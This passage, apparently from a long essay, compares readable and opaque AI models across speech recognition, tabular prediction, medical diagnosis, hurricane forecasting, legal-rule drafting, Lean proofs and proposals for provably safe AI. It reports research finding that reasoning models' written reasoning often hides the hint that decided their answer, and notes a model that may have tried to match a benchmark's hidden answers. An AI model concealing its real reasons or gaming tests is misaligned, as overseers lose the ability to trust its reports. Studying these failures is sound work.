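Maintaining a system's rules can be affordable when its users share the cost. Many drug companies check impurities with Derek Nexus, a rule-based program that predicts whether a chemical is toxic. Lhasa Limited, a non-profit organisation in Leeds, maintains the rules for all of them, so no company has to employ its own rule writers. The companies also have a reason to keep paying, because the ICH M7 guideline requires a rule-based prediction. MYCIN had no group of users to share its upkeep and no requirement that gave doctors a reason to consult it.

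## How much accuracy did opaque learned models add?

Opaque learned models cut errors sharply in speech and image recognition, where the data contain few variables that people can name. On tables of named variables, such as patient records, they were only slightly more accurate than the best readable models, although the newest opaque models have widened the gap.

In speech recognition, the best-documented case, statistical models with partly readable structure replaced hand-written rules in the 1980s, and neural networks began to replace those models around 2010.

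### From rules to hidden Markov models

From 1971 to 1976, the US defence research agency now called DARPA paid several teams to build programs that understood spoken sentences. The target was a 1,000-word vocabulary on a narrow subject, with an error rate below 10 percent. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994) describes early systems as brittle, with one set of rules to turn sounds into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and another to turn phonemes into words. Rules could in theory have solved the problem, but no rule-based system came close to the coverage that general speech recognition needed.

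In his 1977 review of the programme, Dennis Klatt reported that Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, misinterpreted 5 percent of its test sentences. HWIM, from the company BBN, misinterpreted 56 percent, although it accepted a much wider range of sentences. Harpy's builders had compiled information about words, pronunciation and grammar into one large network. The program searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, which was already close to the method that replaced rules.

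A hidden Markov model is a graphical model of a sequence. For each instant, typically a hundredth of a second, it has one hidden variable, whose value is the part of a phoneme that the speaker is producing. One arrow runs from each hidden variable to the next, and another runs from it to the sound measured at that instant. To recognise speech, the system looks for the words that make this product largest:

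P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" 1.5 times better than "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" 1,000 times more often. The odds then favour "recognise speech" by about 667 to 1. (These figures are invented.)

The missing arrows wrongly imply that once the phoneme is known, each sound measurement is independent of the ones around it. A speaker's cold, for example, affects every measurement. The model therefore counts similar evidence many times, like the network with the duplicated medical test. Engineers knew this and compensated by giving the sound measurements less weight than the formula required.

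Engineers supplied recordings with transcripts, and an algorithm adjusted the probabilities to fit them, so nobody had to write down what a "k" sounds like. Fred Jelinek's team at IBM laid the foundations for this method in the 1970s, according to *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013). *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) reports that it reached virtually every speech laboratory after researchers published the theory widely in the mid-1980s.

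By the end of the 1980s, Kai-Fu Lee's SPHINX system recognised 96 percent of words on a DARPA test with a 1,000-word vocabulary, spoken by people it had never heard. It used a grammar that limited which word could come next, and without one it recognised 71 percent. The improvement over rules can't be measured, because the teams of the 1970s used their own tests and counted sentences instead of words.

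### Replacing the part that nobody could read

People could read a hidden Markov speech system's pronunciation dictionary and its table of how often one word followed another. But the system linked phonemes to sounds with Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves. A large system had thousands of phoneme parts, each with dozens of curves in about 40 dimensions, so no phonetician could have checked them one by one.

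The first successful deep networks replaced only these curves in the hidden Markov model. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft tested the change on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. With the same 309 hours of training recordings, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) fell from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent. A system with Gaussian mixtures needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

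This is strong evidence that the network itself was more accurate, since the training data stayed the same. The longer record in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) is a less controlled comparison because the teams used different data and methods.

| System | Method | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University, 2000 | Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
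| IBM, 2004 | Gaussian mixtures | 15.2% |
| Several teams, by 2015 | Deep networks in much simpler systems | 12–14% |
| IBM, 2015 | Several deep networks combined, with more data | 8.0% |
| People (estimate) | | About 4% |

The estimate of the human error rate was probably too low, since Microsoft researchers measured a rate of 5.9 percent for professional transcribers in 2016. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) reports that recognisers have since made fewer errors than professional transcribers on two widely used tests. Many later systems also replaced the pronunciation dictionary and the hidden Markov model with a single network that turns sound into text, which left almost nothing for a person to read.

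### Data without named variables

CHILD, the network for newborn heart disease, needed only 20 variables, and a cardiologist could name all of them. A second of recorded speech is typically 16,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Phoneticians have names for phonemes, but the same phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbours, the speaker and the speed, so "did you" often comes out as "didja".

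Rules are also hard to write for photographs. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Someone could write a rule that a cat has pointed ears, but would then need a rule for finding ears in pixels, at any angle and in any light. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in each photograph. The winning deep network failed on 15.3 percent of the images, and the runner-up on 26.2 percent. The runner-up used features designed by experts, such as summaries of edge directions. Those features had mathematical definitions, but a person who read them would still not have known why the program labelled an image as a cat.

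Language is also hard to capture in written rules, even though words are already named. To work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big," a rule-based program needs facts about trophies, suitcases and fitting, and the next sentence may require entirely different facts. Giving up readable structure lost less in these fields than it would have in medicine, because people had never managed to write down most of what the programs needed.

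### Readable models on tables of data

Medical records, loan applications and court files usually arrive as tables whose columns have names. For such data, Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

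- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts have used. Both were right only about two thirds of the time. New arrests are hard to predict from anything in the files, so there may have been little for a complex model to find.

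Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. If many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, says that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) accepts that readable models are sometimes just as accurate as opaque ones, but calls using only readable models "often a severe limitation".

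Comparisons across many datasets partly support each side. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of additive model, the family that includes the later pneumonia model, against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

A larger and newer comparison is less favourable to readable models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and set up a public ranking that other researchers can add to. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A 400-point lead means a method should beat its rival on about ten datasets for every one it loses.

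The table uses the November 2026 ratings from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model with readable curves. LightGBM combines many decision trees, and TabPFN-3.5 is a neural network trained in advance on other tables. The third column is calculated from the ratings. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than the listed method's, on average.

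| Method | Rating | Expected share of datasets where it beats the EBM | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (opaque) | 1,859 | 97% | 8% |
| LightGBM (opaque) | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 18% | 34% |

A method can win on nearly every dataset by a small margin, so the last column matters more to a hospital than the rating. That column implies that LightGBM's errors were roughly 4 percent lower than the EBM's, and TabPFN-3.5's roughly 14 percent lower. For a readable model with an AUC of 0.86, a 14 percent reduction in error would mean an AUC of about 0.88. That could matter across thousands of patients, but it is much smaller than the one-third reduction in speech errors.

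TabArena also excludes data that shouldn't be split randomly into training and test cases, such as records where conditions change over time. The ranking therefore measures accuracy under unchanged conditions, and correcting a fault like the asthma rule would not improve a model's rank.

### How simple is readable?

The advantage of opaque models also depends on which readable model they are compared with. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets, using a score where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36 and XGBoost, another opaque method that combines decision trees, scored 0.97. But a single decision tree, which people can also read, scored 0.93. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost scored 0.72.

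A simple additive model does badly when variables matter mainly in combination. In an example from Koike's *BAM* (2026), an EBM predicting hourly bicycle rentals with one curve per variable had a typical error of about 100 rentals, and adding terms for pairs of variables cut this to 49. Time of day probably affects rentals differently on working days and weekends, which separate curves can't represent. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when data depend on combinations of three or more variables, though they remain competitive on small tables.

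Koike also argues that the EBM's curves and maps are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike's alternative has just 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or dip. Its errors were about a third higher than the full EBM's for bicycle rentals and about a quarter higher for Californian house prices. On three yes-or-no tasks, its AUC was within 0.02 of the EBM's. Nobody tuned the models in this comparison, so tuning might shrink the gaps. Still, the EBM's score in a ranking overstates the accuracy available to someone who needs a simpler model.

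The TabArena figure for the EBM has a similar problem, because it comes from combining several tuned versions of the model, which are harder to read than one. With default settings, the EBM's rating was 1,192.

### Who supplies the meaningful variables?

Rudin's argument applies to data that already have meaningful variables, which someone has to create. Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network. If an engineer turns a heart recording into 200 derived measurements and gives each a weight, the model is linear but a doctor may not understand any of its inputs.

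PATHFINDER's inputs were meaningful only because a pathologist identified each feature under the microscope, sometimes wrongly. A fair comparison with a neural network that takes the slide image as input would have to include the pathologist's time and mistakes as part of the readable system.

Readable models can take more computing too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially simple models took much longer to train. For predicting numbers, EBMs and methods that search for a formula usually performed best. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which one would be. A hospital would therefore have to try several. That is practical for one important model, but a company that needs hundreds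 of minor ones might reasonably choose a standard opaque method that works well for most of them.

### Programs for medical diagnosis

Diagnosis allows a fairer comparison, because doctors have spent centuries naming symptoms and diseases. In 1994, Eta Berner and colleagues published an evaluation of four commercial programs: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten specialists supplied 105 difficult cases based on real patients.

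The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71 percent of cases. On average, they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the specialists had thought reasonable, and only 19 to 37 percent of their suggestions were relevant. But each program added about two relevant diagnoses per case that the specialists hadn't considered. An editorial in the same journal gave the programs a grade of C.

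DXplain, which computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital developed in 1984, is still in use. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Diagnostic Decision Support Systems More Effective at Diagnosing Disease* (2025) explains that it ranks diagnoses using thousands of disease profiles and findings. In May 2025, Mitchell Feldman and colleagues published a comparison of DXplain with two language models in *JAMA Network Open*. The table converts percentages from Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* into numbers of cases.

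| Program | Correct diagnosis listed, with laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 26 of 36 (72%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| ChatGPT | 23 of 36 (64%) | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| Gemini | 21 of 36 (58%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |

With laboratory results, DXplain led ChatGPT by three cases, which could easily be chance, and the researchers worked for the health system that makes DXplain. Even so, a program with roots in the 1980s performed about as well as general language models trained on far more medical text. DXplain did need help, because it can't extract findings from a doctor's notes and has to be given a list of them.

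Language models have improved quickly since then. In April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues published a study of 21 of them in the same journal. The researchers tested the models between January and December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models worked through 29 standard cases in stages, receiving more information at each stage. Medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference.

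TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had full information. But more than 80 percent of the time, they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions to consider before the answer is clear. Doctors need that list most because it determines which tests to order.

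Rao and colleagues combined five domains of clinical reasoning into one score. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) explains that the score is the area of a shape on a five-sided chart, so one weak domain lowers it sharply. A model with 0.9 in four domains and 0.2 in the fifth would average 0.76, but its shape would cover only 56 percent of the chart.

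The study didn't include DXplain or any other program with readable knowledge, and its cases differed from those used in 2025, so the 90 percent can't be compared with DXplain's 72 percent. Newer language models have appeared since the tests, so the published comparisons don't show how much accuracy a hospital would now gain by replacing DXplain with a language model.

### A hurricane model with a record

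The US National Hurricane Center has much better evidence, because it learns within days whether a forecast was right. Traditional models calculate the weather from equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind's model learned instead from decades of weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls it an open research question how the model predicts so well from data 100 times coarser than traditional models use.

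The center tested the model before relying on it. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the center spent 2024 and 2025 learning about the new tools and "building trust" in them. The center began relying on the model even though researchers are still trying to help forecasters understand why a model gives a particular answer.

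In 2025, the center issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms and 298 for eastern Pacific storms. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared its official forecasts with the main models. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was better from two to five days ahead. The comparison leaves out the first few storms of the season because DeepMind's model wasn't available for them.

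The lead grew in 2026. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by 6 September the model's five-day path forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the official ones. It roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reported that in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

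According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP news report, the center added the model in 2026 to some of the blended forecasts its specialists consult. Specialists still make the official forecast, partly because models' predictions can change abruptly from one run to the next. Lowry says DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. An official who has to order an evacuation may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse six hours later.

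The center's confidence also applies to one model at a time. The European weather centre's AI model did well on storm paths in 2025, but Lowry notes that its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. People could discover this difference without inspecting either model. The officials who listed the polar bear had no such record of forecast accuracy.

### Benchmarks, funding and computing

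Accuracy can't explain the whole shift from expert systems to opaque learned models. Most of the early commercial expert systems that Gill followed up had fallen into disuse by 1992, mainly for managerial reasons. That was about 20 years before a deep network won the ImageNet contest.

Historians also point to a change in how funders judged research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how DARPA, after deep cuts in government funding and many disappointed expectations, needed a way to tell whether its projects were progressing. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which every team received the same task and training data, and an agreed measure scored their programs on separate test data. The paper argues that this helped move the field from written knowledge to machine learning.

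*More than Marketing?* (2024) explains that shared tests, or benchmarks, let researchers measure each small improvement immediately, and that clear tasks made it easier for newcomers to join. A student with a computer could download a dataset and compete, whereas building another MYCIN required years of access to specialists. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, traces the use of benchmarks from a DARPA speech collection and a public archive of datasets to ImageNet.

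*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with people who had worked on language technology. Older participants remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required results. One described the agency's attitude after Anthony Tether became director in 2001 as "show me the metrics". A readable grammar that explained a few sentences well would have been hard to justify with metrics.

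Benchmarks usually give no credit for explanations, or for faults that an expert can find and correct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Bernard Koch and David Peterson's argument that this narrowness partly explains why Bayesian networks and several other methods faded from research after about 2014. Deep networks could reliably score higher with more data and computing, so they were the safest choice for researchers who needed to publish. Opaque models could therefore dominate even where their advantage was small.

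But neural networks didn't do well on benchmarks at first, and some of the people interviewed in 2023 blamed the emphasis on scores for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) adds that many researchers had considered them impractical and theoretically inelegant. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that it took striking benchmark results to overcome the stigma.

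Cheap data and computing are harder to separate from accuracy, because they helped to produce it. Graphics processors made it practical to train large networks, and the internet supplied millions of labelled photographs. Hidden Markov models also improved with more recordings, but in Microsoft's 2011 test the deep network made a third fewer errors when trained on the same recordings, so the better method accounts for a large part of the change in speech recognition. On tabular data, LightGBM's advantage of roughly 4 percent over a readable model is too small to explain why so many organisations chose opaque methods. Convenience and habit probably explain more of that choice.

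## Can language models make explicit models practical again?

Language models can now draft rules, legal code and Bayesian networks in minutes, which removes much of the labour that made older systems expensive. But the drafts often differ from experts' versions, so much of the work shifts to reviewing them. Explicit models look most practical where a computer can do most of the checking, as it can in mathematics.

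Explicit models took considerable labour to build and maintain. XCON's maintainers changed about half of its rules every year, and PATHFINDER's pathologist supplied more than 13,000 probabilities. Cypko, Salim and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* that building a simplified medical network with 94 variables can take 40 hours of teamwork, and one with more than 1,000 variables can take two to three years.

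### Turning laws into code

The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for example to build a wind turbine. Experts wrote the decision rules behind it. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had GPT-5.1 write its own versions of these rules from the legal text and a list of expected inputs and outputs.

Graus could test 58 sets of rules. On average, the drafts gave the same answer as the experts' rules in 51 to 53 percent of test cases. In five attempts at each set, GPT-5.1 produced at least one draft that matched the experts' answers in every test case for 19 of the 58. The drafts might do better with ordinary applicants, because the test counted rare combinations of facts as heavily as common ones. GPT-5.1 also worked without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models would probably do better.

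A draft's structural similarity to the experts' rules was a poor guide to its accuracy. For wind turbine noise, the draft had nearly the same structure as the experts' rules but gave the same answer in only 30 percent of cases. For alarm systems, the draft used two decision steps where the experts had used nine, but its answers matched theirs in every case.

Experts' encodings also differ from each other. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced people independently encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 percent matched in meaning. So when a model's rules differ from one expert's, they may contain a mistake or reflect another reasonable reading.

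Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared rules with real outcomes. South Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized companies. The definition of these companies changed in 2015, but a transitional provision let some keep their status until March 2018. Bae wrote a rule from the law, had language models write others, and checked them all against 10,901 yearly statements in which listed companies disclosed their status.

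| Who wrote the rule | Agreement with Bae's rule | Agreement with the companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Bae | – | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the relevant provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without the text of the law | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Graded only against Bae's rule, Gemini would have had an error rate of about 1 percent. Its answers differed from the companies' statements ten times as often, because it mostly reproduced Bae's reading, including where that reading departed from practice. Some of the differences may come from the companies' own mistakes, and Bae's rule also left out a test of whether a company belongs to a larger group. PATHFINDER's evaluation had a similar weakness because it relied on the judgement of the project's own pathologist.

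### Drawing arrows and filling in tables

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, asked three small language models to propose arrows for 26 published networks that people had built from expert knowledge or research literature. They renamed the variables to make the models less likely to recall the published graphs. The 18 requests for each network cost about a cent in total, partly because two of the models were free to use.

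Together, the language models found 60 percent of the published arrows and pointed 96 percent of those the right way. Programs that learned from 10,000 simulated patients or other cases found 80 percent of the arrows but pointed only 77 percent of them correctly. These programs got the direction wrong more often because the same data can often fit an arrow drawn either way, as with flu and cough. A language model can use written knowledge that flu causes coughs.

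Averaging the two sources gave a better graph than either alone for 22 of the 26 networks, including CHILD, the network for newborn heart disease. On a score that rewards finding real arrows and penalises false ones, where 1 is perfect, the language models got 0.70 for CHILD, the learning programs 0.90 and the combination 0.92.

About 31 percent of the language models' false arrows skipped an intermediate step. If flu causes coughing and coughing causes sore ribs, a model might also draw an arrow from flu to sore ribs. Another 30 percent joined variables that shared a cause, like stained fingers and lung cancer. A reviewer can delete an extra arrow fairly easily. The 40 percent of published arrows that the models missed are more worrying, because each omission adds an independence assumption that is not in the published network.

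The test also left out part of the job, because the experts had already chosen the variables and the simulated data had no errors or gaps. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026), which included real patient data, reports a different result, in which networks from language models captured more of the real links than methods using data alone, but also more spurious ones.

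Someone then has to fill in the probability tables, a step that *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck. The builder can start with a language model's estimate and correct it with data. Suppose a model estimates that 50 percent of allergy patients cough, and the builder gives that estimate the weight of 20 patients. If a hospital has records of only five allergy patients, four of whom coughed, the combined estimate is (10 + 4) ÷ 25 = 56 percent. The records alone would give 80 percent, but five patients are too few for a reliable estimate. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) found that combining the two sources in this way gave better estimates than data alone.

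### What reviewers have to do

Faster drafting makes the quality of review more important. Suppose a language model writes 500 rules, about as many as MYCIN had, and 20 are wrong. If reviewers find a third of the faults, as people working without automated help did in the nuclear industry's experiment, about 13 wrong rules will remain.

Experience doesn't guarantee good review either. Cypko and colleagues gave four clinicians a tool that used a language model to suggest variables and arrows for a network about the spread of throat cancer, and all four produced networks of 9 to 14 variables within an hour. The language model sometimes broke the rules about which kinds of variable could cause others. But the more experienced clinicians also introduced causal errors when they edited its suggestions, while the less experienced ones mostly accepted the suggestions and made fewer errors. Four people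 are too few to show a general pattern.

Comparing several drafts can give reviewers more help. Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models encode ten provisions of European Union law in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026). A program then searched for every combination of facts on which two versions gave different answers. About half of the pairs of versions that had enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one combination. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine models, turned selected disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

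In one story, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited this and four allowed it. The Act has an exception that mentions law enforcement, and the versions differed on whether it covers all police use or only lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators disagree about this too, so a more capable model could not settle the question just through a closer reading. In another story, about a gym contract, one model's version required two conditions where the law required only one.

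This method resembles the older static checks, but it compares independent versions instead of rules within one system. It can't find mistakes that all the versions share. In the gym case, Vernie and Grabmair noticed that two of the models had made another mistake in common, treating one way of meeting a legal test as the only way.

Language models might also reduce the work of updating. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) describes a system that keeps medical guidelines in plain language, so an expert can edit the affected sentences when a guideline changes. This is much easier than learning XCON's rule language. But a language model has to interpret the new sentence, so the expert needs to both read the edit and test its effect.

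### Written reasoning and rule traces

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems to take less work than writing explicit rules, but the text may leave out what mattered most to the answer. MYCIN's rule trace listed the rules that had produced its conclusion, so removing one of them could change the answer. A language model's written reasoning also influences its answer, but so do billions of numerical weights.

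In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer C. If a model switched to C when it saw the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Newer models may differ, but the result shows that plausible reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer.

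Written reasoning can still be revealing. When Bae had models write rules for German hospitals, one response included speculative notes about the benchmark author's code. Bae points out that a model with this suspicion might try to match the hidden answers instead of the law. A reader who finds such a note has good reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

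A system can instead let a language model read the case and let written rules make the decision. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built such a system, called MedDEx, to apply clinical guidelines:

1. Before any patient's case, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the guidelines as code. The researchers revised it using automated audits, example cases and their own review.
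2. For each case, a smaller language model reads the medical record and fills in a fixed list of facts.
3. The rules calculate the cancer's stage, if needed, and follow the guideline to a set of permitted treatments.
4. The smaller model writes the recommendation within those limits.

With the same small model and the same guidelines, MedDEx reached the reference conclusion in 96 percent of cases on one test, while the best method that left the decision to the language model reached it in 84 percent. On another test the gap was less than half a percentage point. The models had only about 8 billion parameters, so a leading model might follow the guidelines much better without help.

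The third step gives a true rule trace, and the same facts always lead to the same path. But the result depends on the facts the model extracted from the record. On lung cancer cases, MedDEx calculated exactly the right stage only about 30 percent of the time with the same small model. Someone auditing a wrong recommendation would have to check the extracted facts against the record before examining the rules. MYCIN also depended on the information physicians entered, but they could ask for the reason behind a question.

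### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the strongest case for combining language models with explicit structure. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check a proof line by line. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. About 45 percent of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

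Nobody has to read a Lean proof to know that it is valid. Lean converts the proof into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however persuasive the argument looks. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that people can export a proof and check it with separate software. So if a language model writes a proof thousands of lines long and the kernel accepts it, the result is proved even if no person understands the proof.

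De Moura gives the example of Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof that settled a problem with a $1,000 prize. The price of finding new results has also fallen. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices, though that excludes the cost of any problems the model failed to solve.

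Someone still has to read the statement that Lean has proved, because McDermott's problem of suggestive names applies to its definitions too. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a language model accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be easy, because every even number is 1 plus another odd number, as 100 is 1 + 99. Lean would accept the proof because it is correct for that definition.

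A reader therefore needs to check the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions. These are often far shorter than the proof, and many definitions come from a shared library that other mathematicians have already examined. Lean could also prove what follows from the certainty factor of 0.6 in a medical rule like MYCIN's RULE036, but only evidence from patients could show whether 0.6 was right.

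### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers hope to use proofs to control powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed that an AI system should come with a model of the world it will affect, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

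For example, an AI system might schedule maintenance for two cooling pumps at a factory that overheats if both stop on the same day. The table uses invented figures.

| Part | In the factory | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Under this schedule, each pump stops on 1 day in 1,000, independently of the other | Whether real pumps behave like this |
| Specification | The chance of overheating must be at most 1 in 500,000 a day | Whether this limits the right danger, and by enough |
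| Verifier | Checks a proof that the chance is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million | Whether the checking program is sound |

The scheduler could be a neural network that nobody can read. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme based on this approach, expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, she calls these "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully".

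The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA originally wanted to show that a leading AI system could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for allowing powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper". ARIA has since cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that better tools for them would be more useful. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

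By May 2026, ARIA had committed all its funding for the tools and was concentrating first on cybersecurity, with power grids and medical devices as later goals. Ammann's main evidence that the method works outside the laboratory comes from an earlier American project, in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood deliberate attacks on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. That is a substantial achievement, but specifying what an operating system should do is much easier than specifying what counts as harm to society.

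Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is working on a different design called Scientist AI, which would predict what is true or likely to happen without trying to bring anything about. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Bengio has suggested using such a predictor as a guard on other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough.

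Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would produce theories that people could examine, but neural networks would still do much of the computation. People would have to inspect the theories, the definition of harm and the assumptions behind the claim that training creates no hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a mathematical safety case for that claim. The safety case is an argument about how such a predictor would behave, so it doesn't show that a full-scale version works. Someone could also turn an honest predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal.

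Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that it can work at the scale of real systems. Ammann concedes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with system size. This objection is weaker than it was in 2024, because language models can now write long mathematical proofs that once took specialists months or years.

The objection about the world model is harder to answer. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, so they can guarantee physical behaviour only as far as the model matches the physical world. Bodies and societies are too complicated to model in the necessary detail, and nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough.

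Even in the factory example, the real chance of overheating is about 50 times the limit if both pumps share a power supply that fails on 1 day in 10,000. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model lacks a variable, as did the Bayesian network that counted one laboratory measurement as two tests. An electrician reading the model might notice that the shared supply is missing, while a more powerful verifier would only confirm the same wrong figure.

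Ammann also wants running systems to compare new observations with the world model. This could reveal within a few months that a pump was stopping more often than expected. But the power supply fails only about once in 27 years, so there might be no warning until the day the factory overheats.
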